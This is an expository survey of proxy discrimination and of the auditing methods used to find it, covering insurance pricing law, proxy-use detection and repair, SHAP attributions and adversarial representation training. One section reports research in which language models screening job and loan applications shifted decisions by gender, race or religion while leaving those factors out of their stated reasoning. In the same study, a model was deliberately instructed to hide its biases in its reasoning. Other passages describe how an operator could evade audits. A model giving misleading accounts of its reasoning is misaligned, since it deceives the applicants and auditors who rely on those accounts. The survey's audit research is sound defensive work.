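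"Virtually inevitable" is a fair description when both conditions hold and the developer trains for accuracy alone. The second condition nearly always holds with rich data, but the first has to be checked case by case. Prince and Schwarcz admit that this is immensely difficult, because one trait can matter for several reasons at once. Women live longer than men partly because of hormones, partly because they smoke and drink less, and partly for social reasons that nobody can measure well. More data would make sex less useful as a stand-in for smoking, but it would also make sex easier to infer and use as a predictor for the other reasons.

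Prince and Schwarcz consider several remedies. One is to forbid all factors except those on an approved list. Under the Affordable Care Act, American health insurers may vary premiums only by age, smoking, region and whether a plan covers a family, which leaves a model very little to draw inferences from. But the insurer also loses legitimate information. Another remedy, from the economists Pope and Sydnor, is to train the model with the forbidden trait included and then assign everyone the population average for that trait. Lindholm and colleagues describe this as essentially their own method. Prince and Schwarcz find it promising but warn that a firm that measures how well a forbidden trait predicts costs may be tempted to use the trait, and that American courts might treat the procedure as discrimination.

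### The line drawn after Test-Achats

European insurers have been subject to a rule of this sort since 21 December 2012. In the Test-Achats judgment of March 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption that had let member states allow different premiums for men and women. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), insurers may still collect customers' sex and use it to assess the risk of a whole portfolio, as long as it does not lead to different premiums for individuals. The discrimination-free price seems to comply, since it never uses a customer's own sex to calculate that customer's premium.

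Under its guidelines, the Commission allows insurers to use factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". A motor insurer may charge more for a larger engine, even though men statistically drive more powerful cars, but may not base the price on the driver's height or weight. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation and do not bind the Court. The underlying directive also lets an insurer use a neutral factor that disadvantages one sex if the insurer can show that the aim is legitimate and the means are appropriate and necessary.

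The rule correctly excludes the car types in the example, which carry no risk of their own. It also sensibly permits telematics, because sudden braking is a risk whoever is driving. But it must either permit or forbid each factor, and many factors both carry a risk of their own and act as a proxy for sex. Smoking is a true risk factor in Lindholm and colleagues' portfolio, so the rule would permit it, yet a model without sex would then overstate its effect more than threefold. Engine size could raise the same problem, since an insurer might lawfully use one surcharge to charge for both the danger of a powerful engine and the likelihood that its owner is a man.

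Prince and Schwarcz would call the second part of that surcharge proxy discrimination, but the guidelines do not separate it from the first. In 2011 an insurer could perhaps defend each factor in its tariff by hand. A learned model combines hundreds of features. Each may be a modest risk factor in its own right, but together they can identify a customer's sex almost as well as the deleted column did. To apply the Commission's test to such a model, an auditor would need data on sex to work out how much of each feature's effect remains once sex is held constant.

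## Defining and repairing proxy use inside a model

An auditor who can read a model's code can search it for a step that works as an estimate of the forbidden attribute. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives a systematic way to do this. Its opening example is the American retailer Target, which drew criticism in 2012 for using customers' purchases to predict who was pregnant and advertising baby products to them. A rule about data flows would not have prevented this, because a shop may keep its own sales records. Datta and colleagues instead require the model to behave as if it had no information about pregnancy, so it may not use purchases as a stand-in.

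### Four retailers

They compare four retailers that advertise baby products. Suppose that half of all customers are pregnant and that each customer buys one of four equally popular products. Pregnant customers buy prenatal vitamins or scent-free lotion, and the others buy alcohol or camping gear. Half of each group look at advertisements.

| Retailer | Who gets the advertisement | Share of pregnant customers | Share of other customers |
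|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | Customers whose pharmacy records show a pregnancy | 100% | 0% |
| Inferred use | Buyers of vitamins or lotion | 100% | 0% |
| No use | Buyers of vitamins or camping gear | 50% | 50% |
| Masked use | Buyers of vitamins or lotion who look at advertisements, and buyers of alcohol or camping gear who ignore them | 50% | 50% |

Everyone who looks at the masked retailer's advertisement is pregnant. The retailer hides this by sending just as many advertisements to people who will never read them. An auditor who only compared how often pregnant and other customers receive the advertisement would clear both this retailer and the one that does not use pregnancy. Splitting the customers by whether they look at advertisements would reveal the targeting, but the auditor would have to guess that this split matters, out of the great many that a model with hundreds of features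 allows.

### Association and influence

Datta and colleagues treat a model as a program and split it into a sub-computation $p_1$ and the rest of the program, $p_2$, which takes the result of $p_1$ as one of its inputs. For the masked retailer, $p_1$ could compute whether a customer bought vitamins or lotion. They then measure two things.

The first is how closely the result $P$ of the sub-computation is associated with the forbidden attribute $Z$:

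$$d(P,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(P\mid Z) + H(Z\mid P)}{H(P,Z)}.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits, and $H(P\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $P$ that remains once $Z$ is known. This measure, normalised mutual information, is 0 if $P$ and $Z$ are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

The second is the influence of the sub-computation on the decision:

$$\iota = \Pr\big[\,p_2(X, p_1(X)) \neq p_2(X, p_1(X'))\,\big],$$

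where $X$ and $X'$ are two people drawn at random. The auditor leaves everything about the first person unchanged except the answer of $p_1$, swaps in the second person's answer, and counts how often the decision changes. A model has $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-proxy use if it contains a sub-computation with an association of at least $\varepsilon$ and an influence of at least $\delta$.

In the masked retailer's program, the question about vitamins and lotion has an association of 1 with pregnancy. Swapping in another customer's answer changes the answer half the time, and each change reverses the decision, so the question's influence is 0.5. The retailer that doesn't use pregnancy asks about vitamins and camping gear. That question also has an influence of 0.5, but its association with pregnancy is 0.

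The association has to hold in both directions. A customer's full purchase record determines whether she is pregnant, but her pregnancy does not determine the record, so with four products the association is 0.5. In a shop with 1,024 equally likely records it would be 0.1. If prediction in one direction were enough, every model that takes purchases as input would count as using pregnancy. Datta and colleagues point out that, given enough inputs, one can expect to predict any protected attribute from all of them together, so a one-way rule would forbid most machine learning. Under the two-way rule, however, a sub-computation can reveal pregnancy perfectly and still score low because it also carries much other information.

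### Why the auditor must read the program

Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's decisions for each possible input can have four properties that all seem reasonable. First, a model uses $Z$ if it takes $Z$ as an input and its output depends on $Z$. Second, a model that uses $Z$ still does so if someone replaces one of its inputs with a calculation that always gives that input's value. Third, adding or removing an input that has no effect on the output doesn't change whether the model uses $Z$. Fourth, a model does not use $Z$ if all its inputs are independent of $Z$.

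The proof uses two independent coin tosses, $X$ and $Z$, and a bit $Y = X \oplus Z$, which is 1 exactly when they differ. A model that outputs $Y \oplus Z$ depends on its input $Z$, so it uses $Z$. Replacing $Y$ with $X \oplus Z$ gives $X \oplus Z \oplus Z$, in which the two $Z$s cancel. Since $Z$ no longer has any effect, it can be removed from the inputs, leaving a model that outputs $X$. The first three properties imply that this model uses $Z$, but the fourth implies that it does not, because $X$ is independent of $Z$.

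Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by judging the program as written, so that $X \oplus Z \oplus Z$ and $X$ count as different programs. This is why their audit needs access to the code. It also means two models that make the same decision about everyone can get different verdicts.

### Finding a proxy and replacing it with a constant

The detection algorithm uses a dataset that includes the forbidden attribute to measure the association and influence of each of the program's sub-expressions. In a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, the sub-expressions are the questions and the branches below them. The algorithm returns the location of every proxy that exceeds the thresholds.

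A second algorithm repairs the model by replacing the proxy, or an expression inside or next to it, with a constant. It tries different replacements and keeps the one that reduces accuracy the least while bringing the association or the influence below its threshold. In the masked retailer's program, it could replace the question about vitamins and lotion with a fixed "yes". The retailer would then advertise to every customer who looks at advertisements, pregnant or not. The algorithm repeats this until no unacceptable proxy is left, and it doesn't require retraining or knowledge of how the model was trained.

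In their main experiment, Datta and colleagues imagine a financial company that predicts who has a high income but does not want to use marital status. They trained a decision tree on UCI Adult, a set of US census records for about 48,000 people, without the marital status column. The tree contained a strong proxy based on the "relationship" column, which has values such as husband and wife. They then deleted that column too and retrained. The new tree contained another proxy, the combination of being 31 or younger, being of one particular sex, and having a capital loss of at most 1,882.50 dollars. Its association and influence were both about 0.1. Deleting the age, sex and capital loss columns as well could have harmed the model's performance, whereas the repair algorithm removed the proxy and left most of the tree unchanged.

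To measure how much repair changes a model's answers, the researchers took a tree that predicts pupils' grades and inserted into it, at random places, a second tree that predicts whether pupils drink alcohol. The detection algorithm found the inserted tree every time. After repair, the share of pupils for whom the model still gave its original answer fell linearly as the inserted proxy's influence grew, so removing minor proxies changed few answers. This share measures agreement with the unrepaired model, and some of the drop may not make the model worse, because the original answers depended on the planted proxy.

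Repair can leave a suspicious question in the model and reduce its influence. In a companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), the same group looked for proxies for gender in the census data. The repaired tree still began with a question about relationship status, but the algorithm had replaced a question about education further down with a constant, so relationship status made much less difference to the result.

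### Which proxies to allow

The algorithms cannot decide whether a proxy is acceptable. Datta and colleagues leave this to what they call a normative judgment oracle, in practice a company's lawyers, ethicists and engineers, who review each proxy the software finds. In the model of pupils' grades, one proxy for drinking was whether a pupil studied for less than a certain time each week. The researchers consider this acceptable because study time is clearly relevant to grades, but they would have been more concerned if the proxy had been the father's education alone. In a model that used Indonesian survey data to target contraception advertisements, women's education was a proxy for religion, which they also consider potentially troubling.

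People also have to choose $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and the law gives little guidance on their values. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) examines the closest legal concept, direct discrimination in EU law based on a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. Courts require the criterion to have had a significant influence on the outcome, which resembles a threshold for $\delta$, but they have set no clear limit for how strong the link must be.

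Normalised mutual information also doesn't measure the link that courts look for. In a British case, a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The court found direct discrimination because everyone the rule disadvantaged was a man, even though it affected only men aged 60 to 64. Across all visitors, pension status reveals little about sex, so an auditor using normalised mutual information would find only a weak association.

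### Proxies in several pieces

The detection algorithm considers one expression at a time, so it can miss a proxy that the program computes in pieces. In the retailer example, an ordinary decision tree would probably test for vitamins and lotion in two separate questions. Each question has an association with pregnancy of only 0.21, because half of the pregnant customers bought the other product, and an influence of 0.31. If the retailer that does not use pregnancy also asks about vitamins and camping gear separately, its questions have the same scores. With a threshold of 0.2 for both measures, the algorithm would flag both retailers, and with a threshold of 0.25 it would clear both.

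Datta and colleagues acknowledge that many weak proxies can add up to a strong one and that their software does not detect this. They also assume an honest operator, but a retailer that wanted to evade the audit could deliberately split its questions without changing any decisions.

In a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, an auditor can search for combinations. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, count as a possible proxy any sum

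$$P = \alpha_1\beta_1X_1 + \dots + \alpha_n\beta_nX_n, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1,$$

where $\beta_i$ is the model's weight for feature $X_i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the fraction of that term to include. They measure association by the squared correlation between $P$ and $Z$, and influence by the variance of $P$ divided by the variance of the model's output. Checking every subset of terms, as the 2017 algorithm does, takes exponentially longer as the number of features grows. Yeom and colleagues turn the search into an optimisation problem that a computer solves in less than a second.

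In one study, a model was trained to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 features, none of which directly measured race. The single feature most closely associated with a community's racial make-up had an association of 0.73. A combination of 58 features had an association of at least 0.85 and an influence of 0.34 on the model's predictions. An auditor who inspected each feature separately would have missed this stronger association.

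Yeom and colleagues also let the auditor exempt one feature whose use is justified, and check whether a proxy remains without it. They tried this on an approximate copy of a model that the Chicago police used at the time to estimate who would be involved in a shooting. The proxies for race were weak, and exempting gang membership made them weaker. In the crime-rate model, exempting any one feature made little difference, because related features formed proxies that were nearly as strong.

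### Testing the features instead of the model

Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity (how well someone could reconstruct a protected characteristic from a feature) from proxy use (how far the feature determines the model's output). Sharma's Bayes factor test measures only capacity, so a lender can run it before training any model. In one simulation, the test detected a proxy that AUROC, which averages over everyone, missed. Members of the protected group were concentrated in a narrow band in the middle of a feature's range, so ranking people by the feature gave an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. Yet 91% of the people in the most revealing tenth of the data were group members. In the census data, the test flagged "husband" and "wife" as proxies for sex, as well as work in private households, a job held by only 242 people, 94% of them women.

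The test does not cover combinations of features. In the swimming pool case, neither age nor pension status alone reveals much about sex, but a 62-year-old who had not reached pension age was certainly a man. Weerts and colleagues call such a combination a complex proxy. Sharma concedes this limit and would leave complex proxies to separate checks for unequal outcomes.

This gap also affects Sharma's remedy. Lenders usually delete a feature that they have identified as a proxy, and the model becomes less accurate. Sharma instead trains an "adjuster" $g$ that computes a correction from the applicant's other features $X_o$ and adds it to the proxy feature $x_p$:

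$$x_{\text{adj}} = x_p + g(X_o).$$

In simulations, the adjustment cut the feature's proxy capacity by 35 to 72%. Where the feature was a strong predictor, adjusting it preserved 68 to 90% of the accuracy that the model would have lost if the feature had been deleted. But the model also receives $X_o$, and a flexible enough model can learn to compute $g(X_o)$ and subtract it, which restores the original feature. The adjusted feature and the other features together therefore contain exactly as much information about the group as before. The method helps a lender pass a test of single features but does not ensure that the model has stopped using the forbidden information. Upstart, which funded the research, has applied for patents on parts of the method.

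### Auditing without the code

*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) describes an audit that needs only the model's answers, so a regulator could use it without access to a company's code. The auditor obscures the forbidden attribute by changing the data as little as possible until nobody can predict it from the remaining features, then runs the model on the changed data and treats any loss of accuracy as the influence of the attribute and its proxies. In *Disentangling Influence* (2019), Marx, Phillips and Friedler developed a related method that also identifies which proxy features affect the model most, for each person or overall. Datta and colleagues note in their companion paper that the obscuring method works only if the auditor's algorithms can learn how the proxies relate to the attribute. Measuring an attribute's total influence also doesn't show which step of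 the program to repair.

### Neural networks

Datta and colleagues tested their method on decision trees, random forests (which combine many decision trees), and linear models. One could write a neural network in the same programming language, but the program would be prohibitively large, and they left deep learning to future work. A network also rarely contains a test as clear as "vitamins or lotion?", and if it spreads an estimate over thousands of numbers, an algorithm that considers them one at a time will find many weak proxies. Considering a whole layer at once doesn't work either, because the layer carries so much other information that its two-way association with any single attribute is low.

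Later researchers have applied parts of the definition. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured how strongly individual neurons influence the output of image classifiers and then interpreted what the influential neurons represent. They looked for the concepts behind each class of image, not for a forbidden attribute. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) comes closer to testing both conditions. It uses probes to locate information about race and ethnicity in language models, then changes the activity of the neurons involved to see whether the models' behaviour changes. The information was distributed over many units.

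Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found that a language model's internal representations of groups can match the groups' opinions while having little influence on its predictions. Researchers sometimes ask such models to answer surveys as a member of a given group would, for example an Asian Hindu or a young Democrat. Robbani compared the representations of 169 such groups in Mistral-7B, a fairly small model, with the groups' real answers in American surveys. In one small component, groups with similar opinions tended to have similar representations. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error.

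The clearest causal effect appeared for a pair of attributes that the model represented poorly, while the best-represented pair showed no effect that remained significant after statistical correction. An auditor who searches for proxy use only where a probe detects the attribute best could therefore look in the wrong place. The prompts in these experiments stated the identity explicitly, so the results do not show how a model uses an attribute it has to infer.

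## Auditing a model with feature attribution

A regulator can rarely read a neural network as a program, but can still ask which inputs affected a decision. Feature attribution methods assign each input feature a number, its share of the credit for the output. If a lender's model rejects an applicant, the regulator hopes these numbers will show whether the forbidden attribute, or a proxy for it, lowered the score. The most widely used method, SHAP, applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

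### Dividing the credit

Imagine that an auditor reveals an applicant's features one at a time and notes the expected score after each step. Every feature moves the expected score up or down, by an amount that depends on which features the auditor revealed before it. The Shapley value of a feature is its average move over all possible orders. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a formula that amounts to

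$$\phi_j = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\,\big[v(T\cup\{j\})-v(T)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(T)$ is the expected score when the auditor knows only the features in $T$. The values of all features add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average score.

The formula doesn't specify how to compute $v(T)$. A model cannot run with inputs missing, so the auditor has to fill them in with other people's values and average the resulting scores. The auditor can draw these values from the whole population, whatever the known features are (the marginal or interventional version), or only from people who share the known features (the conditional version). According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, the two versions agree only if the features are independent, which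 they are not when one is a proxy for another.

### The copied feature

Janzing and colleagues work out the simplest case in which the two versions give different results. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Suppose $x_2$ is the forbidden attribute, sex, with 1 for men and 0 for women, and $x_1$ is the title on the application form, with 1 for Mr and 0 for Ms. Half the applicants are men, so the average score is 0.5. A man scores 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and each version divides that 0.5 between title and sex.

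| What the auditor knows about the man | Expected score, missing value drawn independently | Expected score, missing value drawn conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Title | 1 | 1 |
| Sex | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The same model passes an audit that uses independent draws and fails one that uses conditional draws. With independent draws, learning the man's sex never changes the expected score, so sex gets zero credit and title gets all 0.5. With conditional draws, sex reveals the title, so learning it raises the expected score by 0.5 if the auditor learns it before the title and by nothing if the auditor learns it after. Sex therefore gets the average, 0.25, which is half the credit.

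If the lender has deleted the sex column, as lenders usually do, the auditor must add it back as an input that the model ignores. The independent version always gives an ignored input zero credit, so an audit using it would clear every model that uses proxies for sex.

Janzing and colleagues still consider it the right version, because it describes what the algorithm computes from its inputs, and this algorithm does not depend on $x_2$. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the disagreement the "indirect influence" debate and points out that someone looking for proxies would want $x_2$ to get the credit that the conditional version gives it. *MCIR* (2026) treats the two results as answers to different questions rather than as a failure of Shapley values. A regulator enforcing purpose limitation seems to need the conditional version.

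But conditional credit measures correlation as well as use. In Lindholm and colleagues' health insurance portfolio, where most smokers were women, conditional SHAP would give a female smoker's sex about a sixth of the credit for her above-average expected claims. The share would be the same for the uncorrected figures, which overstate the effect of smoking, and the discrimination-free figures. Both sets of figures depend only on smoking, so the share depends only on how smoking and sex correlate. The correction reduces the absolute credit, but only because it narrows the whole gap between smokers and non-smokers. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses causal knowledge to separate a feature's direct effect from its effect through other features, but it would classify the entire effect of sex as indirect in both cases.

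Conditional credit also depends on how the table records the data. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that if $m$ columns contain the same information and the model reads only one of them, each column gets $1/m$ of the credit. The auditor must also estimate how the features depend on each other, which is hardest when they correlate strongly. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports simulations in which confidence intervals for features with a correlation of 0.9 missed the true value too often, and more data did not help.

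### The same audit after retraining

Strongly correlated features also make attributions change when a company retrains its model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning free of ties. If two features are interchangeable, training can produce two equally good models, one that relies mostly on the first feature and one that relies mostly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to both models has to reverse between them. The researchers found this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

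They conclude that the result of a SHAP audit for proxies can be a matter of chance. In their example, postcode is a proxy for race, correlates with income, and predicts default about as well as income does. Postcode might rank third in importance after one training run and eighth after the next, even if the lender changes only the random seed.

The ranking of two features is a coin flip only when they are nearly equal in importance as well as strongly correlated, and the paper doesn't make clear how nearly equal they must be. In one of its experiments, at a correlation of 0.9, the ranking still reversed 40% of the time when the two features' effects differed by 0.5, on a scale where the average effect is 1. In another, there were no reversals once the effects differed by 0.2.

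The proposed remedy is to train about 25 models, average their attributions and report indistinguishable features as tied. The averages describe the lender's training procedure, but a rejected applicant is complaining about one particular model. If that model relies on the postcode, an audit that ranks the postcode high is correct about it, even if the other 24 rely on income.

### Questions that attributions cannot answer

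A more general result, from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), concerns what anyone can infer from feature attributions, even for a single fixed model. It covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

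Suppose a user wants to know whether small changes in an applicant's income would affect the score, and has only the attributions to go on. Any rule for deciding this has a sensitivity, the rate at which it detects an effect that exists, and a specificity, the rate at which it correctly reports no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case over possible models,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

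Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which is already as good as the theorem allows.

Two models that use only income can both give an applicant earning 30,000 a score of 0.6, which is also each model's average score. Completeness then requires income's attribution to be zero in both, even though one model's score may be flat around 30,000 while the other's rises steeply. This kind of attribution compares the applicant with the whole population, so it need not show how the score would change if the applicant earned slightly more.

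The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with different behaviour elsewhere, which includes neural networks of moderate size. Linear models lack this flexibility, and attributions identify their effects correctly. The theorem also concerns features with many possible values, so it does not directly cover a two-valued attribute such as sex in the copied-feature example.

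A worst-case theorem could also be irrelevant to the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and tried to use attributions to identify the features whose small changes altered the output most. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, such as the gradient, which measures how fast the output responds to a tiny change, did much better on some tabular datasets but no better on images.

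They recommend querying the model directly, changing a feature many times and recording the outputs. In one example, about 20,000 queries are enough to learn whether changing ten features by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. The test gives no false alarms and detects over 90% of such effects, provided the output never changes faster than the inputs do. A regulator could do this under hosted access, without a copy of the weights. However, the auditor has to know which features to change.

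### Looking for a shortcut nobody has named

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the auditor does not expect. They trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital's tag onto every image from before puberty. In other versions, the shortcut was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They ran the same tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

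To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many it then assigned to the class associated with the signal. They called a network spurious if it reassigned more than 85% of these images and normal if it reassigned fewer than 10%. Since they knew which networks used the signal, they knew what a correct explanation should highlight.

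They scored the maps from four attribution methods by visual similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with identical images scoring 1. When the hand X-rays contained the tag and the network relied on it, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81. But when a normal network received tagged images, its maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 even though it did not use the tag, so an auditor could easily conclude that it did. All four methods performed poorly on the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

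The evidence on unknown signals is weaker than the paper suggests. On images without the tag, maps from spurious and normal networks had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods, which is weak on the paper's own scale. The maps therefore differed, but an auditor who has only the suspect network has no normal one to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) scores explanations differently and concludes that some may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts.

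Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a model. People shown no explanation gave a spurious classifier a median rating of 4. Among people who had not heard about possible spurious signals, each type of explanation lowered the median to 3, a mild warning but not a rejection. Only people who knew about the signals and used TCAV, a method that tests a network's sensitivity to a concept the user supplies, rejected the classifier, with a median of 2.

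An auditor checking purpose limitation falls between these two groups, because they know the forbidden attribute but usually not its proxies. The racial signal in chest X-rays is more like the blur than the tag, because it is spread across the image and clinicians cannot see it.

These experiments also assume that the model's owner cooperates. An uncooperative owner can make the model's attributions look innocent while barely changing its predictions.

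### Measuring indirect influence

*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* accounts for the proxies that the independent version of SHAP ignores. Its audit hides the forbidden attribute in the data and measures how much accuracy the model loses. To hide the attribute, the auditor adjusts each remaining feature so that it has the same distribution in every group, while everyone keeps their rank within their own group. If the 80th percentile of salary is 40,000 for women and 50,000 for men, the auditor changes both to 45,000, and does the same at every other percentile.

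In a test on artificial data, the researchers gave each item a number $A$ and two proxies, $B=2A$ and $C=-A$. A decision tree classified the items perfectly using only $A$. An older audit, which scrambles features to measure their direct influence, correctly showed that the tree did not use $B$ or $C$. In the new audit, removing the information in any one of the three features cut accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing. The lender's model in the copied-feature example would therefore fail the new audit.

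The audit adjusts one feature at a time, so the researchers do not guarantee that it removes all of the attribute's influence. It fails in the case that defeated the linear probe, where a person has the attribute exactly when two features, each +1 or −1, are equal. Each feature alone has the same distribution among people with and without the attribute, so the audit changes nothing. It therefore finds no influence even in a model that multiplies the two features and so tracks the attribute perfectly.

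It can also report influence where the use is legitimate. In the smoking example, the auditor would have to equalise smoking rates between women and men, which would change even the discrimination-free tariff's predictions. The size of that change would combine the information smoking carries about health with the information it carries about sex.

In the hiring audit described in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), people first divide the features into legitimate qualifications and proxies for protected attributes. The software then changes only the proxies and checks whether the decision changes. In the paper's evaluation, attribution size alone failed to identify the decisions that had been altered.

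### Changing the input of a language model

An auditor can test a language model that screens job applications by editing the text and seeing whether the decision changes, even though the text has no columns to attribute the decision to. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automate such tests to look for factors that affect decisions but that the model does not cite in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They call these factors "unverbalized biases", using "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, fair or not.

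Their software first groups similar applications and gives 30 of them to a language model, which proposes concepts that might matter, such as gender or a formal tone. For each concept, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that emphasises the concept and one that removes or reverses it. Another check discards concepts whose edits also change something else (42% of the candidates). The model under audit then decides on both versions.

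Only pairs with different decisions count as evidence. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants, the model would interview 60 only in the female version and 20 only in the male version. If gender had no effect, these 80 reversals should split about evenly, so a split of 60 to 20 is strong evidence of an effect. The interview rate is 4 percentage points higher for the female versions. The software's statistical test corrects for the number of concepts it tries. The software reports a concept only if the model cites that concept as a reason in at most 30% of the reversals.

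The researchers tested seven models from 2025: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. On 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans, without giving gender or race as a reason. The shifts were about 3 to 5 percentage points. QwQ-32B also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages.

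In a separate test on loans, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religion. It called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in the rejected application, but said creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the approved one. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing the sentence about religion changed its decision.

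To test the software, the researchers told one of the Gemma models to favour or disfavour certain applicants and to hide this in its reasoning. The software found 85% of these planted biases and always identified their direction correctly. It also filtered out every bias that they had told the model to state openly.

A regulator enforcing purpose limitation would want to remove that filter, because using a forbidden attribute is a breach whether or not the model's reasoning mentions it. Grok 4.1 Fast had no unverbalized biases in university admissions largely because its reasoning openly discussed applicants' demographics, in some cases as an argument for admitting them. The filter also fails to recognise proxies in the reasoning, so it can treat a group as unmentioned when the model cites an activity common in that group.

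Unlike probes and attributions, paired edits can establish that a particular change to the text changes decisions, on average, across many applicants, but they do not show how. A name might affect the outcome because the model estimates the applicant's race from it, or because of some other association with the name, and Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a test from outside cannot separate such pathways. An auditor who wanted to repair the model would therefore not know which part to change.

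A negative result is also harder to interpret than a positive one. The software tests only the concepts a language model proposed, and its strict statistical tests miss small effects. An edit that changes only the name leaves the applicant's college, address and writing style in place, and a model that infers race from these may give the same answer to both versions. If the auditor changes the college as well, a shift in decisions may reflect the difference in apparent education rather than race.

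## Training a model not to encode a forbidden attribute

Auditors look for forbidden information in a finished model, but a developer can also try to keep it out during training, by adjusting the network until nobody can read the forbidden attribute from its representation. If this works completely, no later layer can use the attribute, because no computation can recover information that its input lacks. The developer also doesn't need to list proxies such as employment gaps, postcodes and writing style, because they can affect the score only through the representation.

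### An encoder and its adversary

The usual method, adversarial training, uses three networks. An encoder $h$ turns the input $X$, say a CV, into a representation $R = h(X)$. A task head $c$ predicts the permitted answer $Y$ from $R$, such as how well the applicant will do the job. An adversary $a$ predicts the forbidden attribute $S$, such as past illness, from the same $R$. Training looks for a solution to

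$$\min_{h,c}\;\max_{a}\;\; L\big(c(R),Y\big)-\lambda\,L\big(a(R),S\big),$$

where the loss $L$ is a penalty that grows with the error of a prediction, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to hiding the attribute. The adversary improves by learning to read $S$. The encoder improves by helping the task head and making the adversary fail.

Developers often implement this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. In each training step, the encoder processes a batch of CVs, and the task head and the adversary make their predictions. The software then computes gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the losses. The reversal layer passes $R$ forward unchanged but multiplies the adversary's gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back to the encoder. The update therefore changes the adversary's weights to improve its predictions and the encoder's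 weights to make them worse. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) still uses this layer to suppress demographic information in a text classifier. Like the car insurer, the developer has to know $S$ for the people in the training data.

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, also describe a variant without an adversary, based on the information bottleneck. It maximises

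$$I(R;Y)-\beta\,I(R;X)-\lambda\,I(R;S),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The $\beta$ term makes the representation discard detail about the input in general, and the $\lambda$ term targets the attribute. Nobody can measure these quantities exactly in practice, so developers optimise an approximation.

### Attackers trained afterwards

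In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether a forbidden attribute is gone once the adversary's accuracy falls to the level of guessing. They trained a new probe, the attacker, on the finished representations. Their main model predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative, and the forbidden attribute was the author's race. The race labels were estimates based on location and wording, so race was unusually easy to read from the text. Half the tweets came from each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

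When the model was trained without an adversary, the attacker identified race from the representation 64.5% of the time. With an adversary, the adversary's accuracy dropped to 49.0%, but the attacker still reached 56.0%, although it had the same architecture as the adversary and learned from the same data. On tweets that neither had seen, the attacker reached 59.7%. Training with the adversary also reduced sentiment accuracy from 67.4% to 64.7%.

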